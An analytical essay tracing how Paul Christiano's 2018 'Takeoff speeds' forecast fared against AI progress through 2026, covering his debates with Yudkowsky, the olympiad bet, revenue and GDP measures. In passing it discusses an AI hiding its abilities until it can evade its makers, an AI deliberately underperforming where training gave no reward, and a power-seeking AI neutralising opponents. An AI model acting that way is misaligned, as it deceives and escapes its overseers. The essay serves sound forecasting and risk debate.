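# How Paul Christiano has assessed AI progress since 2021 against his "Takeoff speeds" view

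## The "Takeoff speeds" view and Christiano's defence of it in 2021 and 2022

In discussions of AI risk, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. A gradual takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems and involve governments, while a sudden one would leave them with whatever safety work they had already finished. The argument over which to expect goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected change over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought the rise to superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano later took over from Hanson in arguing for a gradual takeoff.

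Christiano is an AI safety researcher who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. Christiano expects a continuous takeoff, in which weaker AI has large effects before the strongest AI exists. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from limited effects to overwhelming power with little in between.

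Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", which is misleading because he has years in mind. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On that scale, Christiano expects a moderate takeoff.

### The 2018 essay

Christiano set out the view in "Takeoff speeds", which he posted on his blog in February 2018. He wanted a checkable prediction, so he based it on world output, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubled within a single year. Similarly, he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

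A doubling over four years means growth of about 19% a year, and a doubling in one year means growth of 100%. In the companion condition, the eight-year doubling means about 9% a year and the two-year doubling about 41%. World output currently grows by about 3% a year and doubles in roughly 25 years, so even 9% would be far outside modern experience. The four-year doubling must be "complete" before the one-year doubling begins for the test to mean anything, because any year in which output doubles falls within some four-year period in which it also doubles.

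Christiano started from a premise that few people would dispute, that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He also claimed that the weaker system would already transform the world, with effects on growth and military strength almost as large as the stronger system's. For example, he guessed that an AI strong enough to bring about 50% annual growth would come years before one strong enough for 100%.

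Christiano expected people to see powerful AI coming and to invest heavily in it. If a developer could raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for a less powerful system that could still transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. A fast takeoff would require every investor to miss that chance. He also thought the history of technology supported his view. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception, but thought there were very good arguments for expecting a jump in that case, and he had found none as good for AI.

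He spent most of the essay on reasons why weaker AI might not matter, and he usually answered with an intermediate case. He argued that today's AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be quick, so some AI in between will take an intermediate time. He also argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that if scaling up a trained model could bring a sudden leap, somebody will have trained a slightly worse model first.

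The hardest case for Christiano was that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans do science or build power stations. He replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for those abilities. It had selected them for success at chimpanzee life, which overlaps only a little with science, so a small change could produce a large ability that evolution had never optimized. He argued that AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage and would find such easy gains early. He admitted that he did not feel he understood the case for a fast takeoff, and asked for a better statement of it.

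Christiano also argued that a slower takeoff means more change, sooner. For a given arrival date of superintelligence, a continuous takeoff would have AI already reshaping the economy and the balance of military power in the preceding years, so the strongest systems would arrive in a world in upheaval. Those years would look fairly ordinary in a fast takeoff, which he described as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period of 30% growth in between.

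### The exchange of autumn 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in a chat channel. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued for about two hours. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the fullest record of where they differ.

Yudkowsky first objected to the phrase "more change, sooner", which he called disingenuous. He said that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. People who expect a continuous takeoff usually also expect it later, so measured from 2021, they predict that AI will have its large effects later. He seems right about this, because Christiano's phrase holds only if both sides agree on when superintelligence arrives, and they did not. But the objection leaves open what happens in the years just before superintelligence, which was the essay's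 subject. Yudkowsky also rejected the growth figures that Christiano had attributed to his opponents. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no year of 3,000% growth to observe.

Yudkowsky's central objection was that early versions of a technology need not produce weaker versions of its effects. There were nuclear piles before the first one that sustained a chain reaction, but they gave no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew only somewhat slower than the finished aeroplane. Whether a pile sustains a chain reaction depends on the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. Yudkowsky compared values of 0.999 and 1.001. Over 10,000 generations, the lower value shrinks a reaction to about one part in 22,000, and the higher one multiplies it about 22,000 times. If self-improving AI behaves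 like this, a barely noticeable design improvement could be the difference between a system whose self-improvement dies out and one whose self-improvement keeps accelerating. AI might then be "mediocre at self-improvement" for only a month, or an hour.

He thought a different kind of threshold applied to AI systems that deceive their makers. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well and wait to act until it can hide everything. Its behaviour may therefore change suddenly even if its ability rises smoothly, and nobody outside would see a smaller version of the catastrophe first.

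On the chimpanzee comparison, Yudkowsky accepted that AI developers aim at usefulness and that this might change the shape of the curve, but he denied that it made smooth progress the default again. He argued that natural selection changed relatively few genes behind a chimpanzee-like brain and produced one that could master fields no ancestor had faced. He concluded that such jumps exist among the possible designs for minds, and that someone may come across one before shallower systems have had time to double the economy. Alexander later put rough numbers on the comparison. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year, which would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. But Alexander called the comparison forced and was persuaded that the chimpanzee case deserves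 little weight.

The investment argument drew a separate reply. Christiano's picture requires that nobody can spend a billion dollars on the path to powerful AI before others have spent a hundred million on it. In Yudkowsky's reading of history, many breakthroughs came from odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, where investors were not looking. Trillions could flow into AI in general, and the decisive system could still come from a corner of it. (He also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of the economic statistics, an objection to the measure as well as to the forecast.)

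Christiano answered with an account of how AI would overtake human researchers. When AI contributes 1% as much as they do, doubling its contribution raises the total by about 1%. Once it contributes as much as they do, another doubling raises the total by half. So progress speeds up noticeably around the crossover, but from a rate people already know. He guessed that AI at that point would take about a year to become twice as impactful. The next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. He asked why AI should overtake humans only when it doubles in ten seconds, and not when it first becomes as fast as they are. In reply to the scenario of a system that explodes in a day, he said that a system able to do it in a month would have existed years earlier and exploded first.

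Christiano also had an explanation for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that Yudkowsky cited as a break in the trend. He said such jumps happen when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expected the industry to have spent a total of trillions of dollars on research and to have used up the easy gains at the frontier. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

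Much of this dispute depends on whether "the rate of AI progress" is a measurable quantity. Christiano proposed to measure it by the fall in computing power needed for a given task, or by the quality of output for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky doubted that either would track anything important. Without such a measure, the crossover argument is hard to state, but the chain-reaction comparison has a similar problem, since it needs a multiplication factor that nobody has measured for AI. Christiano's case was somewhat stronger on testability. Yudkowsky said his firmer expectations were about what happens late in the process, and Christiano replied that a view that forecasts little in advance should not get credit when events arrive. They later found one thing to bet on, AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

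### How confident Christiano was

Neither man treated the question as settled, and Christiano's odds were closer to even than the debate suggests. In the online discussion that followed, he put the probability of a fast takeoff, which he defined as a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, at about 30%. He gave 10–20% to the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky describes. Alexander reports the first figure as about a third and says he had not realised this until he talked to Christiano.

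Christiano had meant the four-year threshold to describe growth more abrupt than anything in the historical record, but he accepted that he had been wrong about the record after AI Impacts examined one long series of estimates for world output. It found two occasions, around the agricultural revolution, when output doubled without an earlier doubling that took up to four times as long. He remained sceptical of the numbers, with some reason, because for early history the series combines population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed. The correction makes a fast takeoff less unprecedented than he had supposed, but it provides little evidence about how likely one is with AI.

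### The 2022 post

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to destroy humanity. Christiano replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It consists mostly of brief statements without argument, several of which concern the pace of AI progress.

He still rejected the idea of a sudden catastrophe. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with molecular nanotechnology, he wrote, other AI systems would already have radically advanced human research or killed people in more boring ways. He expected AI to improve AI much as human researchers do, by generating ideas and finding flaws in them, and to get better at this gradually, with no crucial threshold. He thought AI would make small contributions of this kind well before it could double the pace of AI research. Once it could do that, it should also be able to greatly speed up work on AI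 safety, so he thought a feedback loop in AI research would not by itself lead quickly to a lethal situation.

In the post, Christiano also responds to the scenario in which an AI hides its abilities and waits. He argues that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. An AI able to develop nanotechnology would therefore have predecessors that had visibly done something slightly less impressive. A later reviewer of the post, who leans towards Yudkowsky's side, objected that an AI trained where data are plentiful and then used where they are scarce could fail there on purpose, because training never rewarded success in that area. The reviewer also doubted that safety research would speed up along with the rest, since goals in AI research may be much easier to specify formally, and so to train for, than goals in safety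 research. Both objections are compatible with gradual progress, but if they are right, it would be less visible and less helpful than Christiano hoped.

Christiano's list of agreements is more surprising, because he is known for defending "slow takeoff". He thought that most people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable. He considered this transition "more likely to be years than decades", and saw "a real chance that it's months". He expected no strong technical barrier around human level, and thought that AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing a large majority of it within a few years. He also thought that people might not agree that AI was dangerous until it already was.

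Most of this was in the view from the start. In 2018 Christiano warned that the process would take only a few years and that people could easily mishandle it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an earlier critique of his chimpanzee argument, describes his continuous takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view. The four-year test allows for this speed. If each doubling of world output takes half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. The prediction comes true, even though the one-year doubling starts only two years after the four-year doubling ends.

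Christiano's 2022 view is harder to reconcile with his 2018 essay on the question of months. In 2018 he thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would likely be years, not months. In 2022 he gave months a real chance, and for what sounds like a longer stretch of change. He may not have changed his mind since the debate, because putting 30% on a fast takeoff already means giving months a real chance. Still, the 2022 view is somewhat less reassuring in practice than the 2018 essay, in which people would have years to respond to the upheaval.

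The reviewer pressed this point using Christiano's own mathematics. Christiano had favoured a model in which the speed of growth is proportional to the square of the current level, dx/dt = x². Its solution is a hyperbola, x = 1/(T − t), which rises continuously and goes to infinity at a finite date T. He had also described a change of technology as a switch between smooth curves, where the new approach starts worse and later overtakes the old one. The reviewer combined these ideas to argue that AI built expressly to improve itself might follow a steeper hyperbola than AI that only helps human researchers.

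For example, suppose the old curve for world output has eight years left to run when a new curve, four times as steep at the same level of output, catches up with it. Output does not jump at the crossing, but the time remaining falls from eight years to two. Output then doubles in the next year, after growing by only half over the four years before the crossing. This example fails the four-year test even though output is never discontinuous.

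Christiano had answered a similar objection in 2021. He said that in large fields, people notice a new approach and put serious money into it well before it overtakes the old one, so they can watch two curves and estimate where they will cross. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within twenty years, and rather unlikely within five. If he is right, a crossing would seldom be a complete surprise. People who saw it coming would still have to work out how steep the new curve was, and in the worked example they would have two years to act on the answer.

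## Forecasts and bets about what AI could do

Christiano and Yudkowsky kept talking through the autumn of 2021 and spent much of that time looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky had said that events keep surprising people who reason as Christiano does. Christiano thought this was nonsense. If his way of thinking had such a poor record, he argued, it should also do badly on questions about the next few years. He invited Yudkowsky to name any quantity, such as benchmark scores, the economic value of coding models or wages in some industry.

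Christiano and Yudkowsky found very little to bet on. Both made near-term forecasts by extending trends or asking "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. Each also thought that the present world already fit his own theory. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which ones, and admitted that he could not have picked out Go in 2015. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher in the conversations, suggested betting on how many of a set of benchmarks would beat their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky feared that he and Christiano would look at the same past data and arrive at the same number, and they did not make the bet.

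They had more success naming events that would count against their own views. Yudkowsky said that someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model would favour Christiano by perhaps 20 to 1. Christiano said he would worry if AI could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it was still small.

They also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before world output had grown by 7% a year for a sustained period. Yudkowsky's offhand estimates ranged from 40% to 65%, depending on how soon the strongest AI arrived. In November 2026, when Understanding AI reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, growth was still far below 7%. On those numbers, the result favours Yudkowsky, but he had given it less than twice the probability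 that Christiano had. Christiano had also said in advance that such a result would not surprise him much.

### AlphaGo and EfficientZero

AlphaGo was Yudkowsky's main example of a surprise. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, after superforecasters had given it about a 20% chance. Christiano looked up how fast Go programs had improved before that and found that they gained about one "stone" (a roughly fixed difference in playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger than those programs, which is close to the earlier rate of improvement.

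But that version was a prototype, and Christiano thought it fairer to look at DeepMind's later systems. The best of them was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. Some of the gain came from faster hardware, and ratings based on self-play tend to be too high. Christiano had first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the old trend, and after these corrections he settled on about ten.

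Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made the curve look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody in the field had announced a year ahead that the professionals were about to lose, which is a fair complaint about any trend that people draw only after they know the result.

AlphaGo and its successors were a large jump by Christiano's own figures. His defence depends on how little work had gone into Go before DeepMind arrived. Chess would be a better test, because people had been improving chess engines for decades. Christiano asked whether neural networks appeared as a jump on the chess curve. Yudkowsky guessed that they did but had no firm opinion, and Christiano thought the list he had found ended too early to show their full effect.

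In November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up a new case, EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames (about two hours of play), far fewer than DeepMind's MuZero had needed. He said that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". The natural way to measure the improvement was by how many frames the older method would need to reach the same score, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated that the improvement was about fourfold.

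Christiano answered that DeepMind had not designed MuZero to learn from so little play, and that a small academic group already had a better method for doing so when the EfficientZero paper came out. He guessed that the field had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and now fourfold again. EfficientZero mostly combined the academic group's method of predicting the game with MuZero's method of searching ahead. He called a jump of this kind something like a 10% event, and said that anyone who counted it against him should also count all the benchmarks that had improved only modestly. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had worked hard on the same problem and failed, and really surprised if the result had turned out to be the missing ingredient for useful robots.

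Yudkowsky's reply was stronger than his Atari example. He argued that if progress on Atari could jump because the field was neglected, the line of research that leads to the strongest AI might also be neglected and jump. He asked whether Christiano's view required that line to be in the mainstream. Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected anything close to transforming the world to have attracted far more work than language models had in 2021, when he thought that field was still a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than semiconductors. Neither man denied that jumps happen, so the dispute became whether they still happen in fields where many people work.

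On that question, the evidence that troubled Christiano most was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. He had said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than quadrupling the computing power, and more surprised as the field grew. He then looked at the original paper, which reported a saving in computing power over earlier methods of about a hundredfold on English-to-German translation and about tenfold on English-to-French. He accepted this as evidence against his view and said he did not expect more wins that big. He said it would count significantly against him if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory tenfold on translation within the next year.

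### The olympiad bet

They managed to pin down only one formal disagreement, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Every problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. A gold medal usually takes five full solutions, though in some years four are enough.

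Christiano, who had been at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad, first gave AI about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was then about 8% for 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled it to at least 16%. Christiano raised his estimate after reviewing ten past olympiads and finding them easier for a machine than he remembered. He thought a very good theorem prover might plausibly win gold in two of those years and might just manage it in another four.

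Christiano set out the final terms in a February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which covered two events. The first was that an AI built before the IMO would win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and took Yudkowsky's to be 16%. The second was that such an AI would solve the hardest problem. Christiano gave this 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no figure. Christiano defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it was problem 3.

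The credit follows from the ratio of the two forecasts. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano did (0.16 / 0.08 = 2), so a gold should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one "bit" of evidence. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, while someone who had trusted Christiano four times as much would still trust him twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit for Christiano. He warned that even this might be too much, since both men had thought about the question for only a few hours.

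He also said that a gold medal might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change multiplies the odds by about 2.3, slightly more than the single bit, or doubling of the odds, that he was giving Yudkowsky. This seems slightly inconsistent with his statement elsewhere in the post that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had invested in theorem proving. That caveat seems right, and it makes a rise of 20 percentage points in his probability of a fast takeoff look generous.

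A bet on economic growth would have tested their disagreement more directly. In the comments, Christiano offered 25% on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win early only if the world was already close to ending.

In July 2024 DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of that year's six IMO problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. A discussion of the result, *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), quotes the company as saying that some solutions took up to three days. The result therefore fell short of the gold event on both score and time. The hardest-problem event did not happen either. The systems solved problem 6, but that was a functional equation, which is algebra, and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule picked out problem 3, which they did not solve. He had also said that a silver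 medal would not change his views or earn Yudkowsky any credit.

A year later OpenAI reported a gold-level score from an experimental language model. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, gives the score in the announcement as 35 out of 42, which is five complete solutions. According to the announcement, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reached the same score, and both companies' models failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem about covering a grid with tiles. Under the rule, problem 6 was the one that counted this time, so AI had achieved the gold-level score, which was given 8%, but had not solved the selected problem, which was given 4%.

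Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano stated his terms for conceding in a post on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he would give no partial credit. OpenAI's result meets those terms, so Yudkowsky gets his bit. A commenter on the 2022 post reported that the market had resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation. Christiano had also written in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction, but somewhat less.

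His statement on Manifold gives his fullest explanation of why his forecast was too low. He thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they differed most, but he did not consider these the main reasons. He wrote, before the gold medals, that public progress in mathematics over four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. He had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover succeeding by luck in an easy year. Instead, a language model succeeded by writing proofs in English, though his doubts about whether machines could solve hard combinatorics problems remained justified until the bet ended.

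Many others besides Christiano underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but AI did so in 2026.

### Language models and dates

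Language model scaling, the practice of improving models with more computing power, data and parameters, was much more relevant to Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement than mathematics, which was a side issue for both. In 2021 Christiano said that GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, clearly did not understand what was going on, but he did not think it lacked some "core of generality". He expected its successors to "gracefully glide up" to human level with more layers, many small fixes and perhaps a different training objective. Yudkowsky thought that overcoming GPT-3's confusion would take at least one big new idea, and perhaps as many as four.

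Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn this into a bet because they could not agree on what makes an idea big. Christiano listed possible changes to the design, and Yudkowsky labelled several of them large. Christiano then pointed out that the field was already making large changes more than once a year. He preferred to measure a change by how much computing power it saved. If the gain from making a model ten times bigger suddenly broke from its trend, he would count that as significant evidence against his view.

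By October 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Christiano was giving higher probabilities. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel summarises them as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and calls these timelines "relatively modest". The 2022 post gave 25% for transformative AI by 2040. If the two figures refer to roughly the same thing, Christiano had already made the full shift he had said he would make if an AI won an olympiad gold, almost two years before any AI did. The most likely reason is progress in language models.

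He still expected rapid change, telling Patel that without some kind of coordination AI development would be "very fast", a matter of years, while people would want generations to decide what place such systems should have in the world. He also thought that if developers kept training systems the same way, they would probably end up with something that nobody could reasonably treat as a mere tool. His doubts about this approach were mostly about how long it would take.

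Those dates now look late, but that is poor evidence against smooth progress. In 2025, for example, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd writes that one of his mistakes was to overlook that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Steady progress can therefore look negligible for years and then take a score through most of a benchmark's range in eighteen months. The olympiad results look similar, with a silver standard one year and a gold the next. A forecaster could have expected exactly that sequence and still have dated it ten years too late.

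Todd also reports that progress since 2024 has been faster than the earlier trend. Whether this counts against Christiano's view depends on the cause. More spending and computing power would fit his view well, while a few inexpensive ideas with very large effects would fit Yudkowsky's better.

Even a perfectly smooth record would leave Christiano and Yudkowsky's main disagreement open, because it is about what happens once AI does AI research. Yudkowsky did not object to the idea of steady progress before that point, and said he did not know much about that period. He also agreed that an AI able to improve itself to overwhelming power in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. He disputed whether the slower one would come more than two years earlier, which an olympiad medal does not measure.

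## Is AI very useful before it transforms the economy?

Christiano makes two separate economic claims. The first is that AI will do a great deal of valuable work, and earn a great deal of money, before any AI is strong enough to transform the world. The second is that this work will raise world output enough for it to double over four years before it first doubles over one year (the GDP-doubling criterion). The first claim could be true even if the criterion is not met. If AI grew from a thousandth of the economy to half of it in three years, it would earn trillions of dollars along the way, but world output might not complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

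### Christiano's argument from revenue

In 2023 Christiano proposed judging the continuous-takeoff and fast-takeoff views by how much AI earns before growth becomes explosive. In a continuous takeoff, he expected general AI systems to bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year in revenue by then, so that automating the rest of the economy would look like an extension of the trend. The fast-takeoff view implies only that AI will earn less. For that view, he spread the probability evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million a year, which he compared to "ten people in a basement", and $10 trillion.

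Christiano guessed that large general-purpose systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023, two factors of ten above the bottom of the range. A third of the probability in the fast-takeoff forecast was on levels that AI would have passed by then. Continuous takeoff predicted that AI would pass them, so the odds shift in its favour by a factor of 1 / (2/3), or 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would be 3. He complained that people who expected a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, did not accept this as evidence.

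Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects the decisive systems to work quite differently from language models, objected that Christiano had made up a forecast for his opponents. He argued that fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of language models, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He also thought anyone could have foreseen a billion-dollar AI industry, since translation alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists had been using crude translation software since the 1990s.

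Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that weaker systems won't transform the world first, so their growing impact has to count against the view at some point. He allowed that for some people the whole shift might come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Byrnes seems right about the first billion, though his defence gets weaker as revenue rises. The factor of 1.5 assumes an evenly spread forecast, and few people who expected a fast takeoff would have put a third of their probability below $1 billion.

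### A toy economy

Fast revenue growth supports the claim about usefulness, but it makes the GDP-doubling criterion harder to meet. Christiano explained why in reply to a post arguing that AI might hardly affect GDP until it was nearly superintelligent. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year.

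| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3. Over the four years before that, total output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of the doubling the criterion requires. Christiano counted the case as a pass because human output would also be growing. If human output grows by 3% a year, the factor rises to about 2.19, which meets the criterion.

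More generally, suppose human output is constant at 1 and AI output, a, grows g-fold a year. The first one-year doubling begins when 1 + ga = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1/(g − 2). If AI grows faster, its output is smaller when that year begins, so the economy has grown less beforehand. A four-year doubling finishes before that year begins only if g is below about 2.97, or about 3.2 if human output grows by 3% a year.

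The companion condition, that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one, clearly fails. When AI output triples yearly, the first two-year doubling begins once AI output reaches one-seventh of human output. Total output is then only about 14% above its level eight years earlier if human output is constant, or 44% if human output grows 3% a year. With constant human output, the condition holds only if AI output grows less than about 1.72-fold a year. The eight-year condition is far more demanding than the other, though Christiano presented the two as similar in 2018.

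AI is still very useful throughout the table. If human output is $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, AI output is already $1.2 trillion in year 0 and $11 trillion in year 2. The difference between 2.9-fold and 3.1-fold annual growth in AI output determines whether this economy meets the criterion, but it matters little to the people living in it.

Christiano believed that AI output was growing more than threefold a year when he wrote this, and he raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this criterion from 30% to 40–50%. But almost all of that probability was on scenarios near the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for the sudden leaps that Yudkowsky's side describes had fallen below 10%, so he had become more confident in the view behind the criterion.

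Christiano expected the real economy to change more slowly than the one in the toy model, mainly because people and AI complement each other. An AI that can do an hour's work but not a month's still needs someone to plan the month, and that person becomes more productive. These gains arrive early and spread the growth over more years. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that limits on task length alone would make the takeoff unambiguously slow. Another participant thought the effect was small enough to ignore. The effect is obviously large today, as Christiano said, but it will make much difference to the criterion only if it lasts until AI does a substantial share of the world's work.

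### Revenue and growth in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing of 2 November reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, almost two-thirds of the way up Christiano's logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion. The industry as a whole has probably passed $100 billion a year. In 2023 Christiano thought AI revenue was on track for $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, so he was right that it would grow and, if anything, underestimated how fast. But the industry would still have to grow at least a hundredfold to reach the tens of trillions that he expects before explosive growth.

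AI has hardly affected world output. Output grows by about 3% a year, or 13% over four years, and $68 billion is less than 0.1% of it.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, about twelvefold in a year and far above the threefold boundary. If all AI output grew that fast, the toy economy would be only about 10% larger than human output alone when its first one-year doubling began. Fortune also reported that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47%. Slower growth improves the chances of meeting Christiano's criterion, because the toy economy grows more before the doubling year. Even 47% a quarter multiplies revenue by 4.7 over a year, and at that rate the toy economy would grow by about 37% before the doubling year.

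Revenue growth slowed while technical progress sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that the evaluation group METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. A shortage of computing power may explain part of the difference. An AI company can raise sales quickly by moving computers from research to serving customers. Once it has none left to move, its revenue can outgrow its computing power only if it earns more from each unit. One commenter on the forum LessWrong expected Anthropic's computing power to roughly triple in 2027, which at constant revenue per unit would put its revenue growth close to the toy economy's boundary.

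These comparisons are loose because revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI produces. If an AI does a $1,000 job for $10, the company records only $10. Revenue can also overstate what AI adds, since it includes the cost of electricity and rented computers, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. When another firm resells the AI, the same money appears in both firms' sales. An AI that does research for its own developer earns nothing directly, however valuable the research is. Christiano noted that revenue depends on whether a transaction takes place within one firm or between two, and suggested that the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure.

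### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch, even if economists measure it perfectly. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI lead to both this point and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. He therefore sees no reason to expect them at the same time, and thinks the point of no return could easily come years before growth picks up.

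For example, companies might need several years to adopt a new kind of AI across the economy. An AI seeking power would not have to wait for them, because it would only need to neutralise its opponents. Even if progress were gradual, with plenty of warning, the point of no return could come before any unusual economic growth.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Christiano had once compared his kind of takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo replied that the conquests come before the growth in this analogy.

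Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not convinced when they discussed this and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano argued that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. He also objected to the colonial precedent, and Kokotajlo says he takes that objection seriously.

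Christiano's reply deals with only part of the argument. Quick deployment shortens the delay before growth, but an AI might need far less deployment to seize power than to double world output. Deployment may also be slower than he hopes. Economists who study the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer argue that such technologies can reduce output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them. On the other hand, the colonial example shows only that power can shift before growth speeds up. That shift took the Europeans about two centuries, so it is weak evidence about a process that might last a few years.

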